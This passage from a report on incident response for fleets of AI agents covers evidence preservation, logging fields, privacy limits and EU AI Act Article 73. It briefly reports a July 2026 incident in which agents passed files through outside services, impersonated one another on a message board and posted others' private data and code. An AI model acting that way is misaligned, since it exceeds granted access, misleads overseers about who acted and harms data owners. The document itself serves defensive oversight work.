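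For less severe harm, responders can compare the cost of waiting for the copy with the cost of a second incident. Suppose copying takes half an hour, the agents can't be frozen in the meantime, and they cause harm worth 10,000 an hour, as in the previous section's cost example. The delay then costs 5,000. If a second incident, caused by treating the wrong cause, would cost 56,000, copying first is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of that incident by at least 9 percentage points. At 40,000 an hour, the delay costs 20,000 and a second incident about 70,000, so the chance has to fall by at least 29 points. Few responders could count on so large a reduction, so they should normally stop the agents first.

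Even then, responders can save a list of the running agents and a snapshot of the store, which may take only seconds. They can also freeze a sample of agents and end the rest. They should choose the sample at random, because the agents that attract attention, such as the coordinators in July, are not typical. A random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one agent that shows a behaviour found in 5% of the fleet.

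Some evidence is stored on other companies' services. In July, agents also passed files to one another through an external service and through datasets on Hugging Face. Responders who find harmful material on such a service should ask the company to block access to it and keep a copy, since deleting it leaves nothing to examine.

A company can avoid most of these choices by saving each agent's context centrally as it works. Ending an agent then destroys little besides its temporary files.

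### Published advice on what to log

CoSAI adapts each phase of NIST's SP 800-61 revision 3, a set of recommendations for responding to cybersecurity incidents, to AI. For example, it says a company should keep an inventory of its models, datasets, prompts and the software they depend on before an incident occurs. When one does occur, CoSAI advises copying model weights and the state of any vector database (a store that agents search by meaning) before containment.

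CoSAI also lists 12 things to log for each use of a model. The table compares them with what responders need to know to distinguish contagion from a common cause.

| Question | What CoSAI recommends logging | What a fleet also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted, and when? | Time, identity, session number | A separate identity for every agent |
| What had it read? | Prompt, retrieved documents, tool calls | The version of each entry it read, and which agent wrote it |
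| What was it running on? | Model name and version | Tool releases, server and sampling settings for each agent |
| What did it do? | Output, tool calls | A second record that agents can't reach |
| Would it have misbehaved anyway? | Inputs and outputs of all interactions | Keeping the logs of unaffected agents for as long as the others |

The separate identity matters because, if many agents share a login, as they did on OpenAI's first package server, the log shows only that one of them acted. Names inside the messages are weak evidence, because agents can use each other's names. Impersonation caused enough trouble on the July board that 19 agents had published keys for signing their messages by 13 July. METR became confident that most names referred to one agent each only after it could trace messages to transcripts.

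CoSAI justifies most of its 12 fields by naming an outside attack they would help detect, which may be why the list doesn't include the author of a retrieved document. Responders could often identify the author by matching reads with earlier writes, but only if the logs cover both. The matching fails if an agent has since overwritten the entry and the store keeps only the latest version.

CoSAI's newer guidance is better on what to record about a model, while Brezinski and Killalea are more exact about how to copy evidence without changing it. They come closest to conflict over shutting down. Brezinski and Killalea say not to shut a system down until collection is complete and make no exception for urgent harm, although they don't insist that administrators follow their guidelines in every incident. CoSAI asks responders to make copies before containment, but also to consider the effect on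 the business.

Neither document sets a retention period. CoSAI accepts that storage is limited and advises deciding during design what to keep and when to delete it. For a fleet with a shared memory, the period should be longer than a harmful entry can go unnoticed. If an entry sits in memory for a month before an agent acts on it, a two-week log will not show who wrote it.

### Privacy limits

Complete records of a fleet include the customers' files, personal data and passwords that pass through agents' contexts. CoSAI therefore asks for privacy controls on prompt logs. Brezinski and Killalea say that people should not gain access through the evidence to information they would not normally see, and that responders need a strong justification for intruding on anyone's privacy.

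That justification is weakest for the unaffected agents, whose customers had no part in the incident. A reasonable compromise is to save their full transcripts in encrypted form and have analysts start with a reduced record of the model version, the tools each agent used, the shared entries it read and whether it misbehaved. Analysts would open a transcript only when the reduced record leaves an important question unanswered.

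A saved store may also contain other people's property. In July, agents posted private database records and code from Hugging Face to the message board, so any full copy of the board includes them. OpenAI would have needed that copy to learn what the agents took, and Hugging Face would have had good reason to ask who could see it. Responders should encrypt such a copy, limit access to named people and tell the owner what they are holding. If the copy includes personal data, legal deadlines may also apply. CoSAI lists the EU's data protection law among those with strict breach-reporting rules.

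Commercial secrecy also limits the evidence. OpenAI let the investigators read the agents' reasoning in full but publish only 30 raw excerpts, so outsiders have to rely on METR's paraphrases for the rest.

### The European rule on altering a system

The EU AI Act's rules on serious incidents, which the European Commission publishes online as *Article 73*, bear directly on purges and rollbacks. A provider that has reported a serious incident must investigate it without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. If the investigation would change the system in a way that might distort later findings about the causes, paragraph 6 requires the provider to inform the authorities first.

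The provider must notify the authorities but does not have to wait for their permission to purge. The first report is due within 15 days of the provider or the system's user becoming aware of the incident, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days for a widespread infringement. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains that the two-day deadline also applies to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Because the first report may be incomplete, the provider can notify the authorities within hours and then purge.

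The rule's scope is less clear. Paragraph 6 restricts investigations, and a purge done only to stop harm may not count as one. But it also treats corrective action as part of the investigation, so a cautious provider would notify the authorities of a purge or rollback too. The text has no exception for emergencies and doesn't address what a provider does before anyone has recognised the incident as serious. A provider with a complete copy of the store and the old model could argue that purging won't affect a later evaluation, but the authorities might find something missing from the copy.

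The duty falls on providers of high-risk AI systems on the EU market. These include systems used in employment, education, migration, biometrics and access to essential services, as well as safety parts of regulated products. A fleet that screens job applicants could be covered, but the coding agents in the branch example almost certainly would not be. Paragraph 6 does not bind a company that only uses someone else's high-risk system, although that company could destroy evidence the provider needs if it purges its own stores.

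The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the listed fields, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Some systems already on the market also have a grace period.

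Providers will probably not face the reporting duty in Article 73 before December 2027, even though the article itself comes into force on 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page gives the 2026 date, and Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a copy of the amended text, shows why that date still stands. The postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. But the first of the postponed sections defines which systems are high-risk, and until that definition applies, the reporting duty has no systems to cover. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, accordingly says that the duty will apply from December 2027 and August 2028, which seems the better reading.

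The official guidance is also unfinished. The Act required it by 2 August 2025, but the European Commission published a draft that September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), and Latvijas Banka still describes it as a draft. According to Latham & Watkins, the draft repeats the ban on altering the system without informing the authorities.

The July 2026 incident would probably have fallen outside Article 73 of the AI Act even if the high-risk rules had already applied. The Act exempts systems and models developed solely for scientific research (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and OpenAI says the research model was not intended for production. The exemption may not cover a company that tests models to build products, but a cybersecurity benchmark is in any case not one of the high-risk uses. A developer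 such as OpenAI would more likely report through the separate template for general-purpose models with systemic risk.
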